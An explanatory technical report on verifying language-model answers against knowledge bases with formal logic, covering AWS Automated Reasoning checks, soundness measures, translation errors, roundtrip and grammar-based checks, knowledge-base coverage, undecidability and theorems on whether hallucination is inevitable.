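AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, a reference page for developers, says an ambiguous verdict means that the text has several valid interpretations. The models that translate the text into logic can also disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because the policy model contains two variables with overlapping meanings. To help a reviewer find the cause, the service returns two of the conflicting translations and a situation in which one is true and the other false.

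The premises come from the conversation, so a verdict of "valid" means only that the conclusion follows if those premises are true. If an answer wrongly listed Ben's service as 27 months and concluded that he may take leave, it would still receive that verdict unless the policy model contradicted the figure. The verdict establishes local validity given the policy, but not that every premise is grounded.

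An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission rules. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says this is not enough. She would pay $35.75 without credits, but the park sells credits at a discount, and buying $15 of them for $9 lowers her total to about $35.34. Two Claude models wrongly judged the chatbot's answer valid, while the service returned "satisfiable" and showed one case in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't.

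This verdict is better than the models', but still too lenient. "Not enough" ordinarily means that no way of paying would get her in, and the park's rules contradict that. The translation means only that she is not admitted, which depends on whether she buys credits. It leaves out the meaning of "can", much as the misreading of Ana's rule left out "may".

### What 99% soundness means

In the abstract of their paper's first version (November 2025), Bayless, Buliani and colleagues reported that their method "exceeds 99% soundness". An and colleagues define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. By this definition, a check that approved nothing would be 100% sound.

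They tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, of which 377 were valid. They made most of the others by altering valid answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each pair three times, giving 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the policy models beforehand. The table compares the service with LINC, an earlier solver-based system, and with language models that judged the answers directly.

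| Method | Soundness, as defined by An and colleagues | Share of approvals that were right | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, two of three must agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Model as judge, all three verdicts must agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
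| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

At its strictest setting, the Amazon service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Soundness in this report is the share of approvals that were right, which was 94.4%. The service also failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85%.

An and colleagues chose their measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely a request is to receive a wrong approval. This is a reasonable question, but a check can improve its score by approving fewer answers. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning made 49 wrong approvals, but it recognized 3.7 times as many valid answers as the check did, and its approvals were nearly as reliable (92.7% correct, compared with 94.4%). That difference could be due to chance,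 because the check made only 179 approvals, many of them for the same answers in repeated runs.

The researchers regard an unapproved answer as a deferral, since the chatbot can revise it or pass it to staff. That makes sense where a wrong approval would do serious harm. The solver also returns the rules behind its verdict, so a person can check them. But at these rates, most of the chatbot's correct answers would need further revision or review by staff.

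Some of those rejections may not be translation errors. *Know Your Limits*, a study of reasoning about contracts, found that many legally sound inferences do not follow formally unless someone adds unstated assumptions. The solver would reject such an inference even if the translation were faithful.

Human review helped in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Several hours of corrections raised the number of valid answers the service approved from 11 to 20 of 44, and reduced the number of invalid answers it approved from 2 to 0 of 18. The reviewer used some of the test questions while making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller. Even a check that wrongly approved 10% of invalid answers would have a 15% chance of approving none of 18 (0.9^18).

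The review found a common translation error. Near its start, the policy states that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. A later section makes exceptions, including one for passengers who were denied boarding, but the language model had translated the opening statement as a rule without exceptions. When a test answer correctly stated that a passenger who was denied boarding could have a refund, this rule contradicted the one for denied boarding, and the service returned "impossible". The reviewer also found ambiguous wording that no translator could resolve. A passenger may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but the policy doesn't specify whether this applies to someone who waited and then took the flight.

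### Why three translations can share a mistake

Suppose each of three translations of a sentence is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000, and the chance that they are all wrong in the same way is even smaller. But even with independent errors, at least one translation is wrong 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and a rule that requires all three to agree rejects those cases.

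Models that learned from similar text tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each mistranslate 5% of sentences, including 2% whose wording every model misreads. If their other errors are independent, all three are wrong about 2% of the time. Adding a fourth or fifth translation would hardly change this.

In Amazon's results, errors were far from independent. With one translation, the service approved 4.8% of the answers that were not valid. If three translations erred independently at that rate, all three would support about 1 such answer in 9,000. The actual rate was 1.8%, or 1 in 56. Part of the reason is that the three models translate the answer separately but share a single policy model. If that policy model contains "if and only if" where the handbook has "if", three perfect translations of the step about Ben will all lead to the same wrong approval.

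Disagreement between translations is still a useful sign that the original sentence is ambiguous. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For 12 requirements, the translations differed in meaning. In their example, a requirement gives a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C. One translation allows both end points, another allows neither, and a third allows only 40°C. The solver identifies the temperatures on which the translations differ, and the model rewrites the requirement to make the limits explicit.

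All 12 requirements produced consistent translations after rewriting. This shows that the new wording was clear, but an engineer still has to confirm that it sets the intended limits. Hall and Eiers also point out that a model often resolves an ambiguity by choosing the most common reading. If it chooses that reading all five times, this test misses the ambiguity, and later checks can succeed on the wrong requirement.

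Singh and colleagues' system, VERGE, generates three formulas for each logical or mathematical claim and looks for at least two that are equivalent. If the result is doubtful, a model can correct the formula, but the correction must entail the original. This rule is cautious because it makes the claim harder to prove, but it also prevents the model from repairing a formula that was too strong, for example by changing "if and only if" to "if".

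VERGE has language models judge vague or common-sense claims directly instead of translating them into logic. Forcing every claim into logic reduced accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, from 30.5% to 15.2%. Translation also requires a capable model. A model with 20 billion parameters produced well-formed formulas only about 30% of the time, compared with over 90% for larger ones.

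An answer can pass VERGE with an ungrounded claim even when the translations are correct. An entailed claim scores 1, and a claim that is merely possible scores 0.7. VERGE averages the scores, penalizes unevenness, and accepts a consistent answer at 0.75 or above. Ana's four steps, including the invented one about her manager, would score about 0.80 and pass.

### Translating the formula back into English

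Another way to test a translation is to translate the formula back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this for 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. A model translates a rule into a formula, turns the formula back into English, and translates that English into a second formula. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

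If they differ, a model examines the three translations in order, identifies the first faulty one and repairs it. The system then redoes the later translations and tests again, up to three times. The researchers compared this targeted repair with starting again from the original rule. They also used a trained entailment model to compare the original rule with the English version of its formula, and called the result drift when the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory.

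| | Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Traffic, GPT-5.2 | Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | Wildlife, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent before repair | 44.7% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| Equivalent after starting again | 64.7% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Equivalent after targeted repair | 85.3% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 78.9% |
| Drift in rules that passed | 9.4% | 13.7% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| Drift in rules that failed | 13.6% | 34.6% | 45.5% | 37.5% |

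The last two rows refer to rules after targeted repair. Rules that failed drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as those that passed, so the test does carry some information about meaning. (GPT-5.2 did worse at targeted repair because it nearly always blamed the first translation. When Claude did the diagnosis instead, GPT-5.2's results rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.)

Of the 26 rules that no method could repair, some needed a concept missing from the list of available variables, and others combined "and" with "or". Some contained exceptions, which had the opposite meaning after the round trip. The rest had numerical limits that depended on another condition, and the translation often dropped that condition.

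The weakness of the method is that the solver doesn't compare either formula with the original sentence. The model writes the English version from the first formula alone, and the second formula from that English alone. Suppose the first formula is clear but wrong, stating that everyone with 12 months' service takes 10 days' leave. The English version will probably repeat the error, the second formula will match the first, and the rule will pass.

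A correct formula can also fail because a later translation is faulty. Only 25% of Claude's diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules attributed the failure to the first translation, so most of its repairs left the original formula unchanged. Part of the large rise in equivalence after repair came from removing false alarms rather than correcting the formulas a company would use.

A small human check fits this explanation. One of the researchers compared 25 rules with their formulas without knowing which had passed the round trip. The formula was faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that passed and 8 of the 11 that failed, and the other four formulas had only minor errors. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a failed round trip was clearly not good evidence of a bad formula.

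### Comparing a formula with a grammar's readings

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) describes a check that compares the formula with the original sentence and doesn't rely on a language model for its verdict. The check uses a large hand-written grammar of English to find the possible structures of a sentence. Fixed rules turn these into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If it is, the check certifies the formula. It rejects a formula only after it has searched all the readings it can handle and found no match. Otherwise it abstains.

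The test used correct formulas and copies with one deliberate error, such as a reversed "if" or an added "not". Each table cell gives the share of correct formulas accepted, then the share of wrong ones rejected. LongFaithCheck is a new set of long sentences, and PrOntoQA is a set of simple generated reasoning problems.

| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
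| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 80.1%, 97.8% | 94.6%, 98.4% | 98.8%, 49.9% |
| Round trip | 90.3%, 22.0% | 94.2%, 16.0% | 0.9%, 98.8% |

The round trip accepted about four in five of the wrong formulas on the two easier sets, as we would expect if translating a wrong formula into English and back usually preserves it. On long sentences, it rejected almost everything because the small models used here couldn't reproduce the formulas. Stronger models would probably do better on long sentences, but they would not help the round trip detect a formula that was clear but wrong.

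FOL-Proof's perfect scores apply to kinds of sentence that its developers had prepared for. The ProofWriter test seems to include only sentences FOL-Proof could already handle, because in a separate test it abstained on 22% of the correct formulas. Clark and Katz also prepared conversion rules for each benchmark, with help from a language model, and tested the rules on examples from that benchmark.

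Abstaining when a translation isn't certified leaves many questions unanswered if each depends on several sentences. Small language models translated whole reasoning problems, and the system answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question itself. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker, a similar set of rule-based puzzles. Without certification, using the first formulas that would run, it got 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions right, but 14.8% of the answers it gave were wrong.

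When FOL-Proof rejected a formula, a language model had three attempts to correct it. Simply asking it to try again worked in 4.8% of 500 cases, and describing the error raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model the closest formulas derived from the grammar raised it to 62.6%, but the model could then largely copy the answer. If the grammar already supplies a suitable formula, the remaining task is to choose the right reading.

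"Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, and FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either. It also accepted "No A is P" as a translation of "Some A is not P", because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence, a reading English speakers rarely intend. In a staff handbook, such a translation could turn "Some employee is not eligible" into "No employee is eligible", and FOL-Proof would certify it.

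The present version of FOL-Proof probably can't handle Ana's leave rule. Its logic has no functions or equality, so it can't directly represent her 27 months of service as a number and compare it with 12.

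## What a finite knowledge base cannot settle

Even with perfect translations, a solver's verdict would depend on what the knowledge base contains. A finite knowledge base leaves many questions open, and some of its entries may be wrong.

### Open and closed worlds

The two statements about Ana don't mention approval. Whether this means that nobody has to approve her leave depends on how we treat missing statements. A basic claim that the knowledge base does not entail counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption.

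| Claim | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana's manager must approve" | False | Unknown |
| "Nobody needs to approve" | True | Unknown |
| "Ben, with 8 months' service, may not take study leave" | True | Unknown |

The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, because if the timetable lists no train at 9:15, there is none. It doesn't suit a patient's file, because a patient with no recorded allergy may still have one. Groundedness as defined here is open-world, so a check would flag all three claims in the table.

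The closed-world assumption can ground negative claims, which documents rarely spell out. But it also treats true statements as false when the knowledge base omits them. If someone forgot to enter the approval rule, a closed-world check would accept "Nobody needs to approve", and Ana might take leave without a required signature.

The assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose Ana's record states that she works in Leeds or York. The record entails neither city, so a closed-world check would treat both as false, which contradicts the record. It is safer to apply the assumption only to the parts of the knowledge base that somebody knows to be complete. An employer could add the statement "This page lists every way to qualify for study leave", and an open-world check could then derive that Ben doesn't qualify.

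(The phrase has another meaning in research on machine learning. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, calls a world closed when the cases a model meets resemble its training data.)

### How coverage affects what a flag means

Coverage is the share of true claims in a domain that the knowledge base entails. Suppose a model writes 100 steps, 90 of them true and 10 false. Suppose also that the knowledge base contains no falsehoods and entails 60% of the true steps, and that the check makes no mistakes.

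The check accepts 54 of the 90 true steps and flags the other 36. It also flags all 10 false steps, because true premises cannot entail a false conclusion. Of its 46 flags, 36 (78%) fall on true steps.

All 46 flags are correct, since none of those steps is grounded, but someone who took a flag to mean "false" would usually be wrong. If *t* is the share of steps that are true and *c* is the coverage, the share of flagged steps that are true is *t*(1 − *c*) / [*t*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *t*)].

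| Coverage | Flags per 100 steps, if 90 are true | Share of those flags on true steps | Share on true steps, if 99 are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 30% | 73 | 86% | 99% |
| 60% | 46 | 78% | 98% |
| 80% | 28 | 64% | 95% |
| 90% | 19 | 47% | 91% |
| 95% | 14.5 | 31% | 83% |
| 99% | 10.9 | 8% | 50% |

If 90 of 100 steps are true, the knowledge base must cover more than about 89% of the true ones before most flags fall on false steps. If 99 are true, it must cover more than about 99%. So the more accurate the model, the more complete the knowledge base must be for most flags to mark errors. Trained checkers such as HalluGuard showed a similar effect, but their false alarms were the checker's mistakes, whereas here even a perfect check flags true steps that the knowledge base doesn't cover.

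Separating "contradicted" from "unsupported" helps a great deal. Suppose the knowledge base also settles 60% of the false steps by contradicting them. The check then labels 6 steps "contradicted", all of them false, and 40 steps "unsupported", of which 36 are true and 4 are false. Of the unsupported steps, 90% are true, the same share as among all the steps, so in this case the label "unsupported" carries no information about truth. It would be evidence that a step is false if the knowledge base settled a larger share of the true steps than of the false ones.

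### False and outdated entries

If the knowledge base contains a falsehood, the check can accept false steps. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system that has learned that China's capital is Chang'an, which was once correct, although the capital is now Beijing. With that entry, a check would accept "Chang'an". It would also report "Beijing" as a contradiction if the knowledge base includes the premise that a country has only one capital.

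An outdated rule usually does more damage than an outdated record. Suppose Ana's employer raised the service requirement for study leave from 12 months to 36 and nobody updated the handbook. The check would wrongly accept that Ana may take leave, along with everyone else who has between 12 and 35 months' service. If the employer had instead lowered the requirement to 6 months, the old rule would still be true, since anyone with 12 months' service qualifies, but the knowledge base would not cover Ben.

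Dating each entry partly helps. "On 1 March 2024, the requirement was 12 months" remains true whatever the employer does later. However, it entails nothing about June 2026 without the premise that a rule stays in force until someone records a change. If that premise is explicit, a reader can question it and the software can prompt someone to confirm old entries, but the check itself cannot detect that the premise has failed.

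### Contradictory entries

Suppose one page of the handbook states that study leave needs a manager's approval and another states that it doesn't. Classical logic, which solvers such as Z3 use, can derive any claim from this pair:

1. Study leave needs approval (first page).
2. So either study leave needs approval or Ana may take 1,000 days. (An "or" statement is true if either part is true.)
3. Study leave does not need approval (second page).
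4. So Ana may take 1,000 days.

If the knowledge base is inconsistent, a check that tests only for entailment will accept every step of every chain, so the check should test for consistency first. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks return "impossible" when the premises or the policy rules contradict one another, which according to AWS means that no valid conclusion can be drawn.

Contradictions can stay hidden because two if-then rules conflict only in cases that meet both conditions. A statement without a condition causes conflicts more often. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a policy that simply states that the employee is eligible for parental leave, instead of giving a rule about who is eligible. The check then treats every user as eligible, so a question about someone who isn't would contradict the policy.

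Trained entailment models don't derive everything from a contradiction, but a checker that uses one may still accept both "Study leave needs approval" and "Study leave does not need approval" if it accepts any claim supported by the passage that best matches it.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every claim. For each basic claim, a language model answers two separate questions: whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The result can therefore be "both" or "neither", as well as true or false. In their example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether one adopts the perspective of European exploration. (A third value for each question records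 that the model gave no usable reply.)

Applied to the handbook, this approach could mark the approval rule as disputed and leave Ana's start date usable. But Allen and colleagues take their verdicts from the model's memory rather than from documents. The soundness in their title means conclusions follow from the model's verdicts, which may be wrong or have no source.

Paraconsistent logics also have to give up at least one step of the derivation above. Many give up the last one, which infers *B* from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*". People rely on this inference constantly. For example, if they know that Ana works in Leeds or York and learn that she doesn't work in Leeds, they conclude that she works in York.

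### When a search finds only part of the knowledge base

A check against a large collection of documents usually uses only the passages that a search returns. Karpowicz points out that nothing guarantees the search has found every relevant source.

In classical logic, the whole knowledge base entails everything that any part of it entails. Missing a passage can therefore make the check flag a grounded step, but can't make it pass an ungrounded one. This lowers coverage. Suppose that every grounded step in the earlier example needs two premises, and that the search has an independent 80% chance of finding each. It finds both 64% of the time, so effective coverage drops from 60% to about 38%. The check then flags about 65 steps instead of 46, and 85% of the flagged steps are true.

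Exceptions are more dangerous. Suppose a later page excludes apprentices from study leave, but the search returns only the general rule. The check would then accept that an apprentice with 14 months' service may take leave. Someone who read both pages would treat the second as an exception and reject the conclusion that the first seemed to support.

Classical logic does not allow such cancellation. Karpowicz proves that a response derived from authorized evidence stays within what that evidence supports, but the proof assumes that new premises never invalidate earlier conclusions. Handbooks, contracts and laws often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. One remedy is to write the exception into the rule when building the knowledge base: "Anyone with 12 months' service, except an apprentice, may take 10 days' study leave."

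### Claims outside the vocabulary

A formal knowledge base can express only distinctions for which it has variables. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, AWS's check might find the claim valid.

Suppose the policy contains the rule *note* → *late*, where *note* means that the student has a doctor's note and *late* means that the student may submit the work late. The student's text becomes the premise *note* and the conclusion *late*. The conclusion follows validly, but the translation has lost the word "fake" because no variable could represent it.

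A missing variable can therefore do more harm than a missing rule. The student's claim passes the check because the variable is missing, whereas the check would have flagged the claim as unsupported if the rule were missing.

When a check has translated only part of its input, it can report "no translations" alongside other findings, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. In that case, software should not treat "valid" as approval of the whole answer. But if the translating model represents "a fake doctor's note" as simply a doctor's note, the check may have no untranslated text to report.

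The school could add a variable for whether the note is genuine. That would deal with forgeries, but not with a genuine note that has expired or one that belongs to the student's brother. Each new variable also makes the check slower.

### Questions that no procedure can always decide

First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and relations between things, can express most of the rules in a handbook. But entailment in full first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can, for every set of premises and every claim, stop and correctly answer whether the premises entail the claim.

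A program can still search systematically through all possible proofs. It will eventually find a proof of the claim if the knowledge base entails it, or a proof of its negation if the knowledge base contradicts it. If the knowledge base does neither, the claim is unsupported and the search may run forever. No general method can determine whether a search that is still running will eventually find a proof, so the program may fail to identify unsupported claims, which are the most important ones for a groundedness check to catch.

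The reason is Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, first-order premises can describe how it runs so that they entail "this program stops" exactly when it does. A procedure that decided every entailment would therefore also decide, for any program, whether it stops.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses this result to argue that language models must hallucinate. According to the paper, a model asked whether Python code with a complex loop will ever finish must sometimes guess or refuse, and this inevitably leads to hallucination. But only a guess can lead to hallucination, since a refusal makes no claim about the code.

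Designers can avoid undecidability by using a more limited logic. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, list the difficulty of several.

| Logic | What it can express | Is there a procedure that always stops with the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Fixed yes-or-no statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Yes, but no known procedure is fast in every case |
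| Presburger arithmetic | Whole numbers with addition and order | Yes, but in the worst case its running time grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(*cn*)) for a statement of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant |
| First-order logic | "All", "some" and any relations | No |

Propositional logic cannot state a rule about "anyone", so the leave rule has to become a separate rule for each employee. A company with 1,000 employees needs 1,000 rules, and a rule about every pair of employees could need a million. Each new employee requires more rules. Presburger arithmetic can compare Ana's 27 months with the required 12, but it cannot multiply one unknown quantity by another.

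Short workplace rules rarely produce the worst cases, but some ordinary rules are still hard to check. A pension rule, for example, might need exponents to calculate compound interest, and AWS warns that its check may time out or return "too complex" for constraints with exponents.

A time limit makes any check stop. If the check treats every step it can't prove in time as unproven, it stays sound, because whatever it accepts still follows from the knowledge base. It loses some coverage, since a longer search might have found a proof. It should also report "out of time" separately from "unsupported", or somebody may look for a source that the knowledge base already contains.

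### What "Hallucination is Inevitable" proves

Xu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean any departure from the correct output, so their theorems concern false answers rather than ungrounded ones. They assume that every input has exactly one correct output, given by some computable function *f*. They ask whether any procedure for training a model on examples of *f* could produce a model that matches *f* on every input, whatever *f* is.

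The proof that no model can answer every question correctly uses a method called diagonalization. Suppose we list all the models and all the questions. We can then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
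| Model A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | No | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correct answer, by construction | No | Yes | Yes |

Model A is wrong about question 1, B about question 2 and C about question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list that includes every model at every stage of its training. In a variant, each correct answer differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. This variant requires more than two possible answers.

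The proof is valid, but it constructs the facts so that the models err. It shows that for any model, there is some possible world in which the model errs, which does not mean that a model must err about study leave in our world. Bowen Xu makes a similar objection and adds that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them. Another objection is that the definition counts "I don't know" as an error whenever it differs from the one correct answer.

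A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. If it failed on every question longer than a million words, it would fail infinitely often, but hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) develops this point. In Bowen Xu's summary, enough good training data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. Xu accepts this only where new cases resemble the training data, a condition nobody can guarantee in an open-ended world.

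Xu and colleagues limit their result to models that learn about *f* only from training examples. If a model also uses a database or a logic program, it gets other information about *f*, and their general theorem no longer applies. They consider this a potentially effective remedy, but leave open whether it would work on a large scale.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to correction, on the grounds that a second language model used to find errors is subject to the same theorem. Bowen Xu reaches a similar conclusion from the more practical point that a trained detector will also meet cases unlike those it learned from. This applies to trained entailment models and to models that translate sentences into formulas, but not to the solver's derivation, which doesn't depend on training.

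### What Karpowicz's theorems prove

Karpowicz asks a different question: what can go wrong when a model combines information held by its different components. The revised version of the paper models this as an auction. Components such as attention heads, the parts of a network that select relevant earlier words, bid to influence the answer and receive credits or charges for their influence. An ideal auction would have four properties:

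- No component gains by misreporting its information.
- The credits and charges add up to zero.
- Every component with relevant information does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- The model gives the best answer that the reported information supports.

The first theorem shows that these properties cannot all hold when a relevant fact is "contested", which roughly means that all the components hold it. Requiring honest reporting and the best answer determines the total credit the auction must give out. To balance the account, each component must make a payment that doesn't depend on its own report, since otherwise it could gain by misreporting.

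Suppose two components hold the same fact, and the total credit is 1 if at least one reveals it and 0 if neither does. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the first component's payment when the second withholds or reveals the fact, and let *b*₀ and *b*₁ be the second component's payment when the first does so. To balance the account in every case, we need:

- *a*₀ + *b*₀ = 0, when neither reveals it
- *a*₁ + *b*₀ = 1, when only the second reveals it
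- *a*₀ + *b*₁ = 1, when only the first reveals it
- *a*₁ + *b*₁ = 1, when both reveal it

Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives *a*₁ + *b*₁ = 2, which contradicts the fourth. If the components held two separate facts, each worth 1, the fourth total would be 2 and the equations would be consistent.

Karpowicz sets out the conditions on which the theorem depends. Honesty must be each component's best choice whatever the others report. If honesty only has to be the best choice on average, the account can balance. The conflict also disappears if some available response expresses all the relevant truth. Applying the theorem to a real network further assumes that its components behave like these bidders.

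The theorem also does not show that any answer is false or ungrounded. Karpowicz interprets the imbalance as confidence beyond what the components supplied, but correct answers can also have an imbalance. A separate theorem defines a different account for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In its worked example, a tiny transformer correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", yet the account is out of balance by 5.563. Merging two components in the calculation changes this figure without changing the model's output.

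### Asserting only what follows

A system makes no ungrounded claims if it asserts a claim only when a sound check shows that the knowledge base entails it, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Neither set of theorems rules out such a system.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that once a model answers a question outside its training data, diagonalization can produce a world in which that answer is wrong. An entailed claim is true whenever its premises are, so this system's answer can be wrong only in a world where the knowledge base contains a falsehood. The answer would still be grounded in that world, so the theorem adds nothing to the problem of false entries.

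*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a dilemma in which answering leads to hallucination and refusing "reveals incompleteness". Refusing does reveal incompleteness in this system, but that is a different fault from hallucination. Karpowicz's theorem likewise allows a model to avoid fabrication by giving a weaker answer. In one of Karpowicz's examples, a model has information that two countries were discussing a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It can report the talks and add that it has no information about how they ended. Karpowicz objects that users may find such a reply unsatisfying.

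The main drawback of requiring soundness is that the system may answer fewer questions. A system that always abstains is sound but useless. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some domains, no sound program can answer even all the questions that the knowledge base settles.

When the knowledge base is the usual axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication, Imamura's result implies that no program that always stops can answer "yes" to every claim the axioms entail and "no" to every claim they contradict. This holds even if the program may answer "I don't know" to all other claims.

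The reason resembles the liar paradox. For any such program, we can construct a sentence *G* about numbers that amounts to "The program does not answer yes to *G*". If the program answers "yes", the axioms can prove that it does, so they contradict *G*, and it should have answered "no". If it gives any other answer, the axioms can prove that too, so they entail *G*, and it should have answered "yes".

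A program that may run forever avoids this, because it can search for proofs of both the claim and its opposite until it finds one. But it never outputs "I don't know", and it keeps running forever on claims that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

The theorem does not apply to simpler domains either. Imamura notes that complete procedures exist for whole numbers with addition alone, and for real numbers with both addition and multiplication. Most rules about leave and eligibility need only addition and comparison, so Ana will miss far more answers because of gaps in the handbook than because of this theorem.

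Bowen Xu objects to abstention on other grounds. A system that has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should not reply "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. This is a good objection to a system that only looks up stored statements, but it doesn't apply to one that accepts whatever its premises entail, because 1 × 2 = 1 + 1 = 2 follows from the two statements. A grounded conclusion can also be new and surprising, as when someone proves a new theorem from old axioms.

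The system cannot generalize beyond its premises. Bowen Xu cites the story of a turkey that was fed at the same time every day and concluded that it always would be, until the day it was slaughtered. A system that asserted only what followed from its records would have avoided this mistake. But it also would not predict that a drug will help the next patient, even if the drug had helped all 5,000 previous patients.

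To ground that prediction, somebody has to add a premise, such as that the next patient will respond as the earlier ones did. The records make this premise reasonable but do not entail it. A model can generate it as a hypothesis, but a researcher has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to add it to the knowledge base.

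## Requiring a source for every factual premise

Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT lets a language model supply missing premises as common sense, so a plausible invention such as "Study leave needs a manager's approval" can enter a proof. A stricter design labels a claim "verified" only if it traces back to a record. Ren's *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes EG-VAR, which applies this rule to questions about tables.

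### From a table cell to a verified answer

Suppose someone asks "Which crater has the largest diameter?" about a table of craters. EG-VAR answers in five stages:

1. A formal goal fixes what counts as an answer: a name and a number, with verified evidence that the named crater has the largest diameter and that the number is that diameter.
2. A language model, called the solver, requests the largest entry in the diameter column.
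3. An ordinary program, called the runtime, looks it up and records the result. The largest entry is 78, and the same row has "cleopatra" in the name column.
4. A rule written in advance for this table links the stored values to a claim about the world. It states that the name column identifies the crater, so the row with the largest entry gives the crater with the largest diameter.
5. The solver submits "cleopatra" with a proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects it.

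If Lean rejects the proof, the solver can use the error message to try again or request more values. After a fixed number of steps without an accepted proof, EG-VAR abstains.

Only the runtime can add a looked-up value to the proof, so the solver cannot present a remembered figure as a record. EG-VAR has four grades of evidence (verified, supported, plausible and speculative), and a conclusion cannot have a higher grade than its weakest premise. A model can still propose premises, but their grade is at most "plausible". An invented rule about approval could therefore never make the step about Ana's manager "verified".

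The rules in the fourth stage, which Ren calls lifts, state what a reader of a table normally takes for granted. For Ana, a lift might state that the date in the "start" column of her row is the day her service began. That lift would be wrong if the column held the date she signed her contract. A counting lift, such as one from "14 rows match" to "14 people qualify", requires a stronger assumption, that the table lists everyone exactly once. This is a closed-world assumption about that table.

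### What the two theorems leave to trust

Ren proves two theorems about answers that EG-VAR marks as verified. The first is that if the proof file also passes an audit, every table value in the proof came from a recorded tool call, and every other assumption is one of EG-VAR's fixed definitions, Lean's standard axioms or the lifts for that table. The second is that Lean has checked every inference step against those assumptions.

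The audit is a separate script that EG-VAR does not run when it answers a question. The script rejects proofs that use assumptions from anywhere else or that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The first theorem therefore doesn't cover a "verified" label until somebody runs the script. Anyone with the file and the software can run it without a language model.

The theorems leave several things to trust:

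- the runtime, which must run each query correctly and record the true result
- Lean itself and about 1,000 lines of definitions
- the lifts
- the match between the formal goal and the question
- the data in the table

A wrong lift is enough to get a wrong claim verified. Machines did most of the auditing that Ren reports for the lifts. Claude Sonnet drafted them, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults in whole batches but did not edit individual entries. Lean would accept a well-formed lift that picked the wrong column, so GPT-5.4 would have to catch that error.

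A table can need many lifts, and one table of country populations has 63. Ren expects the work to be worthwhile because the same lifts can be reused for every later question about a table. The main test could not measure this benefit because it included only one question about each of 120 tables.

### Results when the goal is supplied

The 120 questions came from TableBench, a benchmark of questions about tables, and Ren's selection process kept only those it classified as unambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them in four ways.

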